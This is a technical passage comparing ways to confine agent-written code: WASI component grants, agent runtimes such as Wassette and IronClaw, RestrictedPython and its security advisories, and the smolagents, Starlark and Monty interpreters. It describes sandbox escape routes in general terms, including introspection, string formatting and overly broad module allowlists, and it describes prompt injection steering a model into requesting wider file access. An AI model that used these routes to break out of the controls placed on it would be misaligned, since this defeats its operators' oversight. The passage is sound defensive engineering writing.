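Preview 2, released at the end of January 2024, replaced plain modules with components. A component describes its imports and exports in WIT, an interface language with types such as strings, lists and records, so the guest no longer has to pass positions in memory by hand. A world is the full list of what a component imports and exports. For the order-report task it could look like this:

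```wit
package shop:report;

interface prices {
  get-price: func(product: string) -> u32;
}

world order-report {
  import wasi:filesystem/types@0.2.0;
  import wasi:filesystem/preopens@0.2.0;
  import prices;
  export make-report: func() -> result<_, string>;
}
```

The component binary contains this information, so a host can read it before running anything. This component does not import sockets, so it cannot open a connection. If a model wrote a version that imported sockets, the host could reject it without examining the program's logic.

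The world shows kinds of access but not particular resources. It says that the component uses files, not which ones. The host's configuration supplies the rest. Every runtime has its own syntax for this, but the content for the order report would be:

```text
directories
  /in     /srv/job-17/in     read-only
  /out    /srv/job-17/out    read-write
functions
  shop:report/prices.get-price    the shop's price lookup
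network         none
environment     none
memory limit    64 MiB
time limit      5 seconds
```

The host puts a copy of `orders.csv` in the first directory and leaves the second empty. Wasmtime supports exactly these two settings for a preopened directory. Read-only access lets the guest read files and their metadata but not change, create or delete anything, including links.

These grants are slightly wider than the task requires, because the guest needs to write only one file but can create any number of files in `/out`. The import list also becomes less informative when the component is a whole Python interpreter, because it covers everything the interpreter might use, whatever the script does.

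### Preview 3: network access for the whole component

Preview 3 became official on 11 June 2026. Most of it concerns asynchronous work, such as waiting for several servers at once. According to WASI.dev's *WASI 0.3*, Preview 2 could not coordinate such work across a chain of components. Preview 3 also changed how a component uses the network.

In Preview 2, a guest needed a `network` handle to connect to a server, and it passed the handle with each call. Bytecode Alliance's *Migrating from WASI 0.2 to WASI 0.3* sets the two versions side by side. Without their return types, they are:

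```wit
// Preview 2
start-connect: func(network: borrow<network>, remote-address: ip-socket-address)
// Preview 3
connect: async func(remote-address: ip-socket-address)
```

`borrow` means the called function may use the handle during the call but does not keep it. Preview 3 removes the handle. The host grants network access once, through the component's world, and every connection the component makes uses that grant.

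The change simplifies programs by reducing seven socket interfaces to two and removing the need to pass a network handle through every function that might use it. Existing network code benefits most, because the usual `connect` call has no parameter for one. A C library written for Preview 2 had to fetch a handle and keep it in a global variable, so the handle did not restrict which parts of the program could use the network.

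The design gives up the ability to specify which authority a particular connection should use. Suppose a component downloads a page from an address supplied by a user and stores the result in an internal database. If it had separate network handles for the public internet and the database, it could use only the first for the user's address, and the connection would fail if the user entered the database's address. With a single grant that covers both, the connection succeeds, and the component is a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler.

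It also goes against the project's earlier direction. Under WASI's design principles, functions that need no handle should be "used sparingly", in cases where a program never has to tell several instances of a resource apart. WASI's original sockets proposal required handles and called for hosts to grant access as granularly as possible. In the Preview 2 definition, as shown on Searchfox, a network handle could represent just part of the network.

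The loss is mostly theoretical for Wasmtime users, because two handles would have made no difference in that runtime. According to a comment in Wasmtime's source code, its Preview 2 handle was only a placeholder, and the runtime checked all permissions against settings stored in the host.

According to Wasmtime's source code, TCP connections, UDP messages and domain name lookups are each off until the host turns them on. The host can also supply a function that approves or rejects each address; the default one rejects them all. Such a function receives the purpose along with the address, so the host can allow outgoing connections but stop the guest from listening for incoming ones. The address is numeric, and many websites can share one, so the host has to check the name elsewhere to permit only a single domain, for instance in its HTTP functions.

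Wasmtime also lets a component import the same socket interface under several names, and the host can attach separate network settings to each. The download component could then have one import for public addresses and another for the database, which would restore the distinction between them. Splitting the program into two components, each with its own grant, is more portable.

Individual sockets remain handles in Preview 3, and so do streams, which carry data piece by piece. Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3* explains that a component which passes a stream to another gives up its own hold on it. With streams, the order report doesn't need a file system:

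```wit
world order-report {
  import prices;
  export make-report: async func(orders: stream<u8>) -> stream<u8>;
}
```

The host opens `orders.csv`, passes its bytes to the guest and writes the guest's output to `report.txt`. The guest cannot create extra files, and there is no path lookup that could go wrong. However, the program must be written for this interface, whereas a program given access to directories can use ordinary file functions.

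Developers will encounter all three versions for some time. According to WASI.dev, more runtimes support Preview 1 than the later versions. Wasmtime runs Preview 2 and 3 components side by side. Rust's compiler documentation lists Preview 3 as available in stable releases from version 1.100.

### Who chooses the grants for an agent

WASI lets the host grant access but does not specify what access to grant. Agent systems built on WASI differ in which party decides.

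Wassette, which Microsoft describes in *Introducing Wassette*, downloads WebAssembly components and offers them to an agent as MCP tools. It can derive the tool descriptions from the binary because a component's functions are already typed in WIT. The components run in Wasmtime with no access at first, and the user decides what to grant. In Microsoft's example, a user asks GitHub Copilot to summarise a blog post with a component that fetches web pages. Copilot asks the user to confirm loading the component, then asks for permission to let it contact `opensource.microsoft.com`, and only then retrieves the page.

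Wassette was designed for published tools, but the same permissions would apply to a component a model had just written. The weak point is the person who approves the requests. Microsoft warns that agents sometimes fail to resolve a permission error on their own and suggests telling them "please fix the permission errors". A user who gets used to typing this may stop reading what each new permission allows.

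In wasm-agent, a prototype coding agent, the model itself proposes the grants. The agent has no shell. To run anything, the model writes a Rust program, a tool compiles it to WebAssembly, and another tool runs it in Wasmtime with a fuel limit of 20 billion units. If the program needs files, the model lists the directories in an argument called `dirs`, and the agent's log records the call:

```json
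{"name": "wasmtime_exec",
 "arguments": {"path": "sort_lines.wasm", "dirs": "job::/work"}}
```

The grant is thus data that other software can read. A reviewer can find out which files a run could have changed by looking at `dirs`, without understanding the Rust code. The log entry for a shell command does not show which files could have changed, because the command may start other programs that can access anything the user can.

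But a logged grant can still be a bad one. If an injected instruction causes the model to request access to the user's home directory, wasm-agent will record the request and then open the directory, unless a supervising program enforces a rule such as "nothing outside the workspace". The format makes that rule easy to write, because it only has to compare paths. The agent's tools for reading and editing files also run outside WebAssembly and need their own rule.

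IronClaw, an agent whose developers made security a main goal, sets the grants in its own runtime. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines it alongside three similar agents. IronClaw runs tools in WebAssembly, lets them access only workspace files, and limits their web requests to approved addresses. Four broad permissions control what a sandboxed tool may do, including reading workspace files and calling other tools.

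This applies only to tools that IronClaw calls directly. Tools that it reaches through an MCP server, a common way to add tools to an agent, do not run in the WebAssembly sandbox. Pirch and colleagues note more generally that a sandbox stops offering complete protection once a skill can use an unrestricted shell, an unsandboxed helper or an unfiltered channel. They also expect finer permissions to cause approval fatigue, in which people accept requests without reading them.

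BoxAgnts uses the same mechanism but grants broad network access. The configuration code published by Guyoung Studio turns on outgoing HTTP, the host's network, domain lookups, TCP and UDP for the tools it runs. The post accurately describes each setting as an explicit authorisation decision, but together they remove Wasmtime's default network restrictions.

BoxAgnts then adds its own filter, which checks each connection against a list of permitted domains and a list of blocked addresses and prevents tools from listening for connections. The filter may work well, but the user has to rely on it, and one mistake in the filter or one careless wildcard in the list of domains opens the network to the guest. A component with no socket import does not carry this risk, because it has no function for connecting.

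### ToolPro and the single mediated function

ToolPro, a system for running agent-written programs next to the web services they use, has the narrowest interface in this group. In *Beyond Static Endpoints*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the guest a single import, `CALL(e, a, eff)`. The guest passes the service operation (`e`), its arguments (`a`), and a declaration of whether the call only reads data or also changes it (`eff`). The guest has no access to files, sockets or other host functions.

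A model on the client writes the program in Rust and sends it to the server. The server rewrites it into a restricted form, compiles it to WebAssembly and runs it in Wasmtime. If compilation or execution fails, the server tries to repair the program a limited number of times. If the repairs fail, the agent goes back to making one call at a time.

If a program updates three customer records and crashes before the fourth, running the repaired program from the beginning would update the first three again. Because every call passes through one host function, ToolPro can log each completed change and its result. On the second run, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the change. If the repaired program alters the arguments or order of changes already made, ToolPro stops replaying and reverts to single calls. ToolPro logs a change only after the service replies, so if the reply is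 lost, a rerun could repeat the change unless the service recognises duplicate requests.

Sending a program saves time only if it replaces enough separate calls. For *N* calls, ToolPro estimates the saving as

Δ*T* = (*N* − 1) × (*T*_RTT + *T*_DEC) − *T*_BUILD,

where *T*_RTT is the time for a message to reach the server and return, *T*_DEC is the time the model needs to decide on one call, and *T*_BUILD is the time to write, compile and, if necessary, repair the program. ToolPro sends a program when the result is positive.

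Liu and colleagues compared single calls with one program that makes all the calls, using a task with eight calls and varying the network delay. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, single calls took 15.3 seconds and the program took 15.6. At one second, single calls took 22.5 seconds and the program took 16.5. Each extra second of delay adds about eight seconds with single calls and one second with the program, so the two methods take the same time at a delay of roughly 140 milliseconds.

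The main experiments used three open-source applications: Memos for notes, Directus for databases and MinIO for file storage. The client was in Beijing and the server usually in Sydney. On simple tasks with ten calls, ToolPro was faster than an ordinary agent in every case and reduced the data sent by the client by up to 85.3 percent. Harder tasks gave these results:

| | Ordinary agent | ToolPro |
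|---|---|---|
| Three tasks with branches and several updates: time | 30.2 s | 17.9 s |
| The same three tasks: share correct | 60% | 93% |
| One task across two services: time | 52.7 s | 24.5 s |
| The same task: share correct | 20% | 80% |

The gains in accuracy are large, but the samples are small. The default was five runs per task, so 20 percent is one success and 80 percent is four. Switching off the replay of completed changes raised the average time on the first three tasks from 17.9 to 21.5 seconds. It also made ToolPro abandon the program in 3 of 15 runs, compared with none when replay was on.

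Results also depended on the model and the language. On one of the harder tasks, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview succeeded in every run and Qwen3-Coder-Flash in 80 percent. In a comparison on the same task, Rust programs were correct 80 percent of the time and took 19 seconds on average, while Go programs were correct 40 percent of the time and took 50 seconds. In the simple tasks, writing the program was the slowest stage, at over seven seconds. Compiling it took about five seconds and running the sandbox about two and a half.

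These experiments measured speed, traffic and accuracy, and did not include attacks on the sandbox. In capability terms, the design has one weakness: `CALL` identifies an operation by name, much as `open()` identifies a file, so a guest that holds `CALL` can request any operation the service offers. The code behind `CALL` has to filter those requests, and the component's imports do not show which operations the program will use. If each operation were a separate import, the host would set the allowed operations when it links the program. A guest given only `get_price` could not request a refund, because it would have no way to refer to the refund function.

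## How RestrictedPython rewrites and guards Python code

RestrictedPython is a library for enforcing grants inside CPython, the standard Python interpreter. It checks and rewrites a script before CPython runs it, so that reading or changing part of an object first calls a function that the host chose. The library comes from Zope, a web application server that lets users write scripts in the browser, and Zope releases have included it since at least 2004.

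Confining a script this way is harder than confining a WebAssembly guest. A Python script that may call `get_price` has the function object itself, which sits in the same memory as the host's other objects and refers to some of them, whereas a WebAssembly guest has only a number that identifies the function, and the function stays with the host.

### From source text to guarded code

Python normally parses source text into a syntax tree, compiles the tree to bytecode and runs the bytecode. The tree represents the program as nested nodes. For example, `line.strip()` becomes a call node containing an attribute node, which contains a node for the name `line`. RestrictedPython's `compile_restricted` function takes the place of Python's own `compile` and changes the tree before compiling it to bytecode.

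A component called the transformer visits each node in the syntax tree. It has a method for each kind of node it recognises, and that method keeps the node, rewrites it or reports an error. According to RestrictedPython's *Contributing* page, the transformer rejects any kind of node it has no method for, so most new Python syntax stays unavailable until a maintainer adds a method for it. Python itself then compiles the altered tree, because the bytecode has to suit the interpreter that will run it.

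These are the main rewrites:

| In the script | After rewriting |
|---|---|
| `x.name` | `_getattr_(x, "name")` |
| `x[0]` | `_getitem_(x, 0)` |
| `x.name = 5` | `_write_(x).name = 5` |
| `x[0] = 5` | `_write_(x)[0] = 5` |
| `for y in x:` | `for y in _getiter_(x):` |

The functions on the right are guards, which the host supplies to allow or block access. `_getattr_` and `_getitem_` return the attribute or item, or raise an error. `_write_` receives the object that the script is trying to change and returns it if the change is acceptable.

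Scripts may not use names that begin with an underscore. Many of Python's internals have such names, and so do the guards, so a script that could define its own `_getattr_` could bypass the host's version. Since 2019 the transformer has also rejected imports of the form `from a import *`, which could bring in such names without their appearing in the script's source.

### The order report before and after

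The first version of the order report, which opens its files by name, compiles without complaint. It fails when it runs, because the reduced set of built-in functions that RestrictedPython recommends has no `open`. The version with handles works. After rewriting, it looks roughly like this:

```python
def make_report(orders, get_price, report):
    total = 0
    for line in _getiter_(orders):
        product, quantity = _unpack_sequence_(
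            _getattr_(_getattr_(line, "strip")(), "split")(","),
            shape, _getiter_)
        total = _inplacevar_("+=", total, int(quantity) * get_price(product))
    _getattr_(report, "write")(f"Total: {total}\n")
```

Here `shape` stands for a small record of how many values the script expects from each line. RestrictedPython leaves the call to `get_price` unchanged because a script that holds the function may call it.

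The host has to supply everything in this code that begins with an underscore. A strict version could be:

```python
from io import TextIOWrapper
from RestrictedPython import compile_restricted, safe_builtins
from RestrictedPython.Guards import guarded_unpack_sequence

allowed = {(str, "strip"), (str, "split"), (TextIOWrapper, "write")}

def read_attribute(obj, name):
    if (type(obj), name) not in allowed:
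        raise AttributeError(name)
    return getattr(obj, name)

def add_in_place(operator, x, y):
    if operator != "+=":
        raise ValueError(operator)
    return x + y

names = {
    "__builtins__": safe_builtins,
    "_getattr_": read_attribute,
    "_getiter_": iter,
    "_unpack_sequence_": guarded_unpack_sequence,
    "_inplacevar_": add_in_place,
}
exec(compile_restricted(source, "<agent>", "exec"), names)
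names["make_report"](orders, get_price, report)
```

`TextIOWrapper` is Python's type for an open text file. The entry for `write` covers both `orders` and `report`, but writing to `orders` fails because the host opened that file read-only.

The host does not supply `_write_`, because this script never assigns to an attribute or an item. `report.write(...)` reads an attribute and then calls the result, so it goes through `_getattr_`. If the model had kept subtotals in a dictionary, with a line such as `subtotals[product] = 12`, the script would need `_write_` too.

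The guard in this example permits only three methods. RestrictedPython's ready-made guard blocks the `format` method of strings and any attribute whose name begins with an underscore, but allows most others. The strict guard is easier to reason about, but a model that writes `line.rstrip()` instead of `line.strip()` gets an error and has to try again.

RestrictedPython can report some errors before the script runs. Its *Usage in frameworks and Zope* describes variants of the compile function that return lists of errors and warnings, along with the names that the script uses. An agent's host could pass the errors back to the model, much as CodeAct returns a program's error message. The host can also collect whatever the script prints, because `print` sends its text to an object the host provides.

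### Why the project says it is not a sandbox

The *RestrictedPython* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, says that the package is "not a sandbox system or a secured environment". RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* says that it supplies only "the raw material for restricted execution". The transformer inserts calls to guards, but the host must supply the policy, which determines what the guards permit, which built-in functions exist and which modules a script can import.

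A host can therefore use the library and get little protection from it. RestrictedPython's *Basic usage* begins with an example that compiles a harmless function and passes it to `exec` with no list of names. A script run this way has all of Python's usual built-in functions, including `open`, and can also use the host's global variables. The page later says that hosts should pass restricted lists. Another example in the documentation, which demonstrates printing, uses Python's ordinary `getattr` as the `_getattr_` guard, so a host that copied it would lose the checks in the ready-made guard. A host can also set the policy to `None`, which turns off all the restrictions. The maintainers added that setting to help move Zope packages to Python 3.

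The library offers three sets of built-ins as starting points. `safe_builtins` contains basic functions and types, `limited_builtins` has restricted versions of `range`, `list` and `tuple`, and `utility_builtins` adds the modules `math`, `random` and `string` along with set types. These collections still need review. In 2024 the maintainers advised hosts that could not upgrade immediately to remove `string` from `utility_builtins` because it contributed to an information leak.

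### Policies in service

DjangoMOO, a server for multi-user text worlds, shows how much a complete policy involves. Players with programmer status write "verbs", pieces of Python that run on the server. DjangoMOO's *Why the Verb Sandbox Exists* describes the threat as a legitimate programmer who writes hostile code to read other people's data or gain more privileges. Anonymous visitors are not a concern because they cannot write verbs. DjangoMOO's guards check attribute and item access, block string formatting, and allow only listed methods on database queries.

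The server has four further layers of protection:

- Verbs run in a worker process, separate from the main web process.
- Each command runs in a database transaction, so an error undoes its changes.
- Celery, the software that manages the workers, stops any task that exceeds a time limit.
- The data model checks permissions whenever code saves a record, deletes one or calls a verb.

The permission checks help most when a guard fails. A verb that reached someone else's record by an unguarded path still could not save changes to it. But the checks apply only to saving, deleting and calling, so they would not stop the verb from reading the record. They are also Python code in the same worker process, so a verb that escaped the sandbox completely could bypass them.

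Zope's guards, from the AccessControl package, refer each access to a security manager, which checks the current user's permissions. The same script may therefore work for an editor and fail for a visitor. This is a form of ambient authority, whereas the order-report host relies on handles. RestrictedPython supports both kinds of policy, but only the one based on handles gives a script less authority than its user has.

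Plone, a content management system built on Zope, applies the restrictions to scripts and page templates that people edit through its web interface. Add-ons installed on the server run as normal Python. *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython*, in the Plone 5 documentation, says that RestrictedPython "was bad idea and mostly causes headache" and advises developers to avoid such scripts where they can. It names testing as one difficulty, because the transformer works on syntax trees and a test therefore needs the source text of all the code it runs under restrictions.

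That is a smaller problem for agents, since the host always receives the source text of an agent-written program. But Plone's developers could write an add-on that runs without restrictions, while a host that cannot trust its scripts has to keep the restrictions in place.

### Why one unguarded path is enough

In standard Python, code can follow references from the grants to almost everything in the process. Python programs can examine their own parts while they run. This is called introspection, and debuggers and test tools depend on it. An object refers to its class, a class to its parent classes, and a function to the global variables of the module that defined it. If the shop defined `get_price` in the module that stores its database password, code that is given `get_price` can reach the password.

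Guards have to block every attribute that can give guest code access to the rest of the interpreter. Many of these attributes have names that begin with an underscore, so one rule covers them. RestrictedPython keeps a separate list of those with ordinary names. The list has to be complete, because a single missing attribute can give the guest that access.

A module usually also exposes the other modules it has imported, so a host that allows one large library may unknowingly allow several smaller ones. Agenta, a platform for building applications with language models, used RestrictedPython to run user-written evaluation code. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-27952 Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape, Leading to Remote Code Execution (RCE)*, Agenta had wrongly allowed the numerical library numpy, which made an escape possible until version 0.48.1. Updating RestrictedPython would not have fixed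 this, because the mistake was in Agenta's policy.

Guards also apply only to code that the transformer has rewritten. When a guest calls a library function, that function reads attributes directly. Python's string formatting is the standard example. A format string can tell the formatter to look up attributes, and according to *CVE-2023-41039 Detail* in NVD, the US vulnerability database, whoever controls the string can read everything that repeated lookups reach. The formatter is then a confused deputy, because it uses its own unrestricted access on behalf of a guest that has none. Any built-in function or library that a host allows could have the same weakness, so reviewing a policy means reading the code behind each permitted function as well as the list of permitted names.

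### From rexec to pysandbox

Python once had its own restricted mode. Early Python documentation illustrates it with Grail, a web browser that ran small Python programs from any site on the internet. A trusted supervisor could place such a program in a "padded cell" and decide what it could use. The `rexec` module provided the restricted environment, and its companion, `Bastion`, controlled access to individual objects. O'Reilly's *Restricted Execution*, part of a programming handbook, said that "Python makes it easy to impose appropriate restrictions on untrusted code".

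The Python developers disabled both modules in version 2.3, in 2003, because of security holes they could not easily fix. They had just reworked Python's class system, which gave programs new ways to move from one object to another. They removed the modules entirely in Python 3.

In February 2009 a programmer known as Tav tried again on a smaller scale. He published a module that let code read files but not write them, and challenged others to write a file despite it. People soon found several ways, and Tav fixed the module after each one.

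Victor Stinner, a CPython core developer, made the most sustained attempt with pysandbox, which left the script's source unchanged and removed dangerous attributes from Python's own types. In November 2013, after about three years of work, he told the Python developers' mailing list that he now considered the design broken. A flaw anywhere in CPython's large body of C code could defeat the protections. They also made the language hard to use, and a script could not even delete a dictionary entry. He recommended running the entire Python process inside an operating system sandbox.

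RestrictedPython has outlasted all of these. Its changelog goes back to 2004 and lists no numbered vulnerability through the end of 2022, although a few entries describe loopholes that the maintainers closed. Rewriting the source has an advantage over pysandbox's method, because the transformer can reject a construct before it reaches the interpreter, but Stinner's objection about the C code applies to both methods.

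Zope's long record is weaker evidence about hostile scripts than its length suggests, because only people with high privileges can write scripts in an ordinary Zope or Plone site. Intruder's *CVE-2023-37271*, a summary of the most severe flaw so far, says that sites where untrusted users can do so are "likely to be extremely rare". For most of its history, then, the library has mainly run scripts by people who already had considerable control over the server. Agent-written code, by contrast, may include instructions from anyone whose text the model has read.

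### Advisories since 2023

The maintainers have published six advisories since the middle of 2023, all of which appear in GCVE's *Restrictedpython* list:

| Published | Identifier | Kind of flaw | Score out of 10 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | CVE-2023-37271 | Access to interpreter internals through attributes that the library did not block | 9.9 | 5.3, 6.1 |
| August 2023 | CVE-2023-41039 | Unguarded reads through string formatting | 8.3 | 5.4, 6.2 |
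| September 2024 | CVE-2024-47532 | Information leak through error objects and the `string` module | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| January 2025 | CVE-2025-22153 | Bug in CPython's handling of one kind of error clause | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-55830 | Incomplete check of names, which let scripts replace guards | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| September 2026 | CVE-2026-76825 | Unguarded reads through a formatting class in the `string` module | 8.4 | 8.4 |

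The first of these is rated Critical and the rest High. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the 8.7 in Intruder's *CVE-2024-47532* is based on a newer version of the scoring system. For both 2026 flaws, the fixed version came out weeks before the advisory, so hosts that updated promptly had the fix before the details became public.

Two of the flaws, from 2023 and 2026, involved string formatting. The 2023 fix was meant to cover the formatting class as well as the methods of strings, but the 2026 flaw still let scripts misuse the class when a host gave them access to it or to the whole `string` module. A host with a short list of permitted modules, like the one for the order report, was not exposed.

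Zope had to fix the 2023 formatting flaw separately in its AccessControl package, which had the same vulnerability. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2075* lists the fixed versions of AccessControl and refers to the RestrictedPython advisory for the corresponding problem. The same could happen to any host that writes its own guards. If RestrictedPython's maintainers fix a ready-made guard that the host has replaced, the host's developers have to notice the advisory and make the change themselves.

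The January 2025 flaw was a bug in how the CPython interpreter ran `try/except*`, a construct for handling several errors at once that RestrictedPython had allowed since November 2022. The bug could let code bypass the restrictions. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026), the maintainers thought the bug should be fixed in Python and removed RestrictedPython's support for the construct in the meantime. RestrictedPython's security therefore depends on CPython being secure, as Stinner had warned. Some newer interpreters for agent-written code do not use CPython or its objects.

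### Endless loops and full memory

RestrictedPython does not limit a script's running time or memory. Its guards run when a script reads an attribute or item, starts a loop over a collection, or changes an object. `while True: pass` does none of these, so it runs forever without triggering a guard. The restricted `range` in `limited_builtins` does not prevent long loops, because a script can keep its own counter. A script can also fill the memory by repeatedly doubling a string.

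In a simple setup, the script shares a process with the host, so an endless loop blocks whatever is waiting for its result, and running out of memory can crash both. Permitted modules can also cause delays. Collective Ambidexterity's *About RestrictedPython*, a guide for Plone site builders, warns that a script that fetches a web page blocks execution while it waits.

As with WebAssembly, the remedy is to run the code in a separate process that the host can kill, with resource limits set by the operating system. DjangoMOO limits running time this way, through Celery, but none of its four layers caps memory. The host can also give the process fewer permissions, which limits the damage if code escapes the sandbox.

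### A new audit for every Python release

RestrictedPython works only with CPython, and each version supports particular CPython releases. In June 2026 its documentation listed Python 3.10 to 3.14. For every new Python release, the maintainers read the list of changes, compare the old and new syntax tree definitions, write tests, and review the list of dangerous attributes.

Python 3.15 shows why rejecting unknown syntax is not enough. RestrictedPython's *Changes from Python 3.14 to Python 3.15* reports two new features that the transformer would have accepted, because neither introduces a new kind of node. One is the lazy import, which loads a module only when the program first uses it. Python represents it as an ordinary import with an extra marker but loads the module through a different function, so the host's import guard would not have run. The other, unpacking collections inside a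 comprehension (a compact form of loop), would have bypassed the `_getiter_` guard. The maintainers now forbid both explicitly. The same review found that the list of dangerous attributes lacked those of asynchronous generators, a feature Python had had for years.

The RestrictedPython prerelease of 29 May 2026 was the first to run on Python 3.15, and its changelog includes the warning "No security audit has been done so far". An automated installer can install such a version without anyone having checked it for the new Python or seen the warning.

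A few volunteers do the work. The maintainer icemac (2025) wrote in *Support Python 3.14* that the project usually waited for the final Python release before publishing its own, in case of late changes. Another maintainer, dataflake, objected that they then had to rush everything when nobody had the time or motivation. They agreed to start the audit at the first release candidate, about two months before the final release.

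Fixes also take time to reach users who install the library through their operating system. In autumn 2026, Debian's *restrictedpython* page still listed RestrictedPython 8.0 for the stable version of the Linux distribution, with both of that year's flaws unfixed. Debian rated the flaws as low priority, which may be reasonable for a Zope site whose administrators write all the scripts, but a host that runs agent-written code should install the current version from PyPI.

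## Python interpreters written to have no host access

RestrictedPython has to guard so many paths because its scripts run in CPython and use CPython's objects, which refer to one another and to the host's objects. Some developers of agent software have written new interpreters instead. The local executor in smolagents, an agent library from Hugging Face, interprets scripts itself but still gives them CPython's objects. Monty, an interpreter that Pydantic wrote in Rust, uses its own objects, so a script holds no references into the host's memory.

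### smolagents: a new interpreter with Python's own objects

A smolagents agent writes its actions as Python, and by default `LocalPythonExecutor` runs them in the host's process. Like RestrictedPython, it parses the script into a syntax tree, but it then evaluates the tree one operation at a time instead of passing it to CPython. To run `int(quantity) * get_price(product)`, it evaluates the two calls and then multiplies the results.

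According to an early edition of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the executor raises an error for any operation it has no code to handle. It imports only modules on an approved list and limits the number of operations to stop endless loops. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* says the current version also stops a script after 30 seconds by default. RestrictedPython doesn't limit the number of operations or the running time.

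But the values a script handles are ordinary Python objects. When the script uses `get_price`, the executor works with the host's actual function, and code can reach other parts of the host through that function. The executor therefore has to check what the script reads, as RestrictedPython's guards do. Hugging Face also added a check on every value an operation returns, to catch dangerous functions and modules.

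These checks have missed at least two escapes. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), published in July 2025, records an escape through modules and functions that the executor permitted. The flaw was rated High, at 7.6 out of 10, and fixed in version 1.17.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) rates the same flaw Critical, at 9.9, because it assumes that the attack needs no user action and that the damage spreads beyond the library. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), from September 2025, records another escape, also rated 7.6, caused by incomplete checks on Python's special double-underscore attributes.

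An attacker could exploit the September flaw with only a prompt injection. Hugging Face had argued in its early documentation that a targeted attack would require tampering with the model itself, and that this was unlikely with a well-known model.

Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, describes the local executor as "best-effort mitigations only" and tells developers not to run untrusted code in it, but to use a container, a cloud sandbox or a WebAssembly build of Python instead.

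Adding modules to the approved list weakens the executor further. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* recommends leaving the list unchanged and writing narrow tools for anything that involves databases or the internet. For example, if a developer approves the `requests` library, a script can contact any address the host can reach. Miggo's *CVE-2026-2654* attributes this weakness to the sandbox's design rather than a coding error.

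Hugging Face also claimed in its early documentation that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. This is a fair conclusion about sandboxes that share CPython's objects, but it doesn't necessarily apply to an interpreter that has its own.

### Starlark: a Python dialect without input or output

Starlark is an older language that looks like Python but has no access to the host. Google created it, originally as Skylark, for the configuration files of its build tool Bazel, which has to get the same result every time it reads a file. The language therefore has no way to open a file, use the network, read the clock or get a random number. A script works with basic values such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries, and calls whatever functions the host has added. Interpreters exist in Java, Go and Rust.

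The order report needs few changes:

```python
def make_report(orders, get_price):
    total = 0
    for line in orders.splitlines():
        product, quantity = line.split(",")
        total += int(quantity) * get_price(product)
    return "Total: %d\n" % total
```

The host reads `orders.csv`, passes its text to the function and writes the returned text to `report.txt`.

Standard Starlark has no `while` loops and forbids recursion, and a `for` loop can only iterate over a collection of fixed length. Every script therefore finishes eventually, which is not guaranteed in WebAssembly or Python. A host still needs limits on time and memory, because a few nested loops can run for years and a loop that doubles a one-item list thirty times produces more than a billion items.

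Starlark's missing features are a bigger problem for agents than for build files. Starlark has no classes, and it has no `try` statement, so a script cannot recover when a tool call fails. A model that writes ordinary Python will often use a feature that Starlark lacks.

### Monty: Python with separate values

Monty handles host access as Starlark does but supports more of Python, including classes, exceptions and asynchronous functions. It still supports only a subset of the language and cannot install third-party packages. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, it reads scripts with the parser from Ruff, a tool that checks Python code, and runs them on its own bytecode machine. It contains no part of CPython, and scripts cannot call native code.

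A string or list in a Monty script is a record in Monty's own memory. A script can use introspection to examine an object and follow its references, but these lead only to other Monty values. A host function appears in the script as a name, possibly with a description, while the function object stays in the host. The script therefore cannot follow `get_price` to a password stored in the same module, whereas unguarded code under RestrictedPython could. A WebAssembly guest is similarly limited, because it refers to `get_price` only by number.

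Monty can even offer `exec()` and `eval()`, because the code passed to them runs in the same interpreter, under the same limits and grants as the calling script.

According to Monty's *Security model* page, scripts have no ambient authority by default except access to a clock and a source of random numbers. Without grants, a script cannot read a file or an environment variable, open a network connection or start another program, because the interpreter has no operations for doing so.

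### Pausing at a host call

The following program runs the order report in Monty. The host passes in the text of `orders.csv` and gets back the text of the report, so the script needs no file access at all:

```python
from pathlib import Path
from pydantic_monty import Monty

code = r"""
total = 0
for line in orders.strip().split('\n'):
    product, quantity = line.split(',')
    total += int(quantity) * get_price(product)
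f'Total: {total}\n'
"""

limits = {'max_memory': 20_000_000, 'max_feed_duration_secs': 1.0}

with Monty(request_timeout=10) as pool:
    with pool.checkout(limits=limits) as session:
        report = session.feed_run(
            code,
            inputs={'orders': Path('orders.csv').read_text()},
            external_lookup={'get_price': get_price},
        )

Path('report.txt').write_text(report)
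```

According to Pydantic, Monty copies everything in `feed_run`'s `inputs` argument into the script before it starts, but looks up a name in the `external_lookup` argument only when the script uses it. A name that appears in neither raises an error.

When the script reaches `get_price(product)`, Monty has no code for that function. It pauses the script, keeping its variables and its place, and sends the host the function's name and arguments. The host runs the real function and sends back the result, which Monty uses as the value of the call. Suppose the file contains three apples at 40 pence each and two pears at 55:

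| What the script does | Where it stops | What the host returns |
|---|---|---|
| Reads `apples,3` | `get_price("apples")` | 40 |
| Sets `total` to 120 and reads `pears,2` | `get_price("pears")` | 55 |
| Sets `total` to 230 | End of the script, with the result `Total: 230` | |

`feed_run` answers each call automatically. A host can inspect calls first by using `feed_start`, which returns control to the host at every pause. The host can then supply a value, raise an error inside the script or defer its answer. Each pause identifies the source text that caused it, so the host can show a reviewer which call is waiting.

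By default, Monty allows 1,000 of these exchanges per session. The report script calls `get_price` once per line, so it would fail on a file with more than 1,000 orders. The host could raise the limit, or the script could store each price in a dictionary and call `get_price` only once per product.

### Saving a paused script

A paused Monty script has no open files, network connections or threads. Its whole state is in the interpreter's memory, so the host can save that state as a sequence of bytes, called a snapshot, and resume the script later on another machine.

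Saving a script's state partway through is useful when a person has to approve a step. Suppose a script works through customer complaints and calls `issue_refund`. The host can save the script's state at that point, ask a manager, and resume when the answer comes the next day, whereas a normal subprocess would have to keep running overnight.

The snapshot does not contain the grants. According to Pydantic's *Snapshots*, the host that resumes the script has to supply the functions, directories and clock settings again, and Monty cannot check whether the directories are the same ones. The host therefore needs its own record of what it granted. The execution time the script has already used carries over, but its count of host calls resets to zero.

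Pydantic suggests resuming one snapshot in several sessions to explore different outcomes. This is safe for calculations, but if the rest of the script sends an email, every session will send it.

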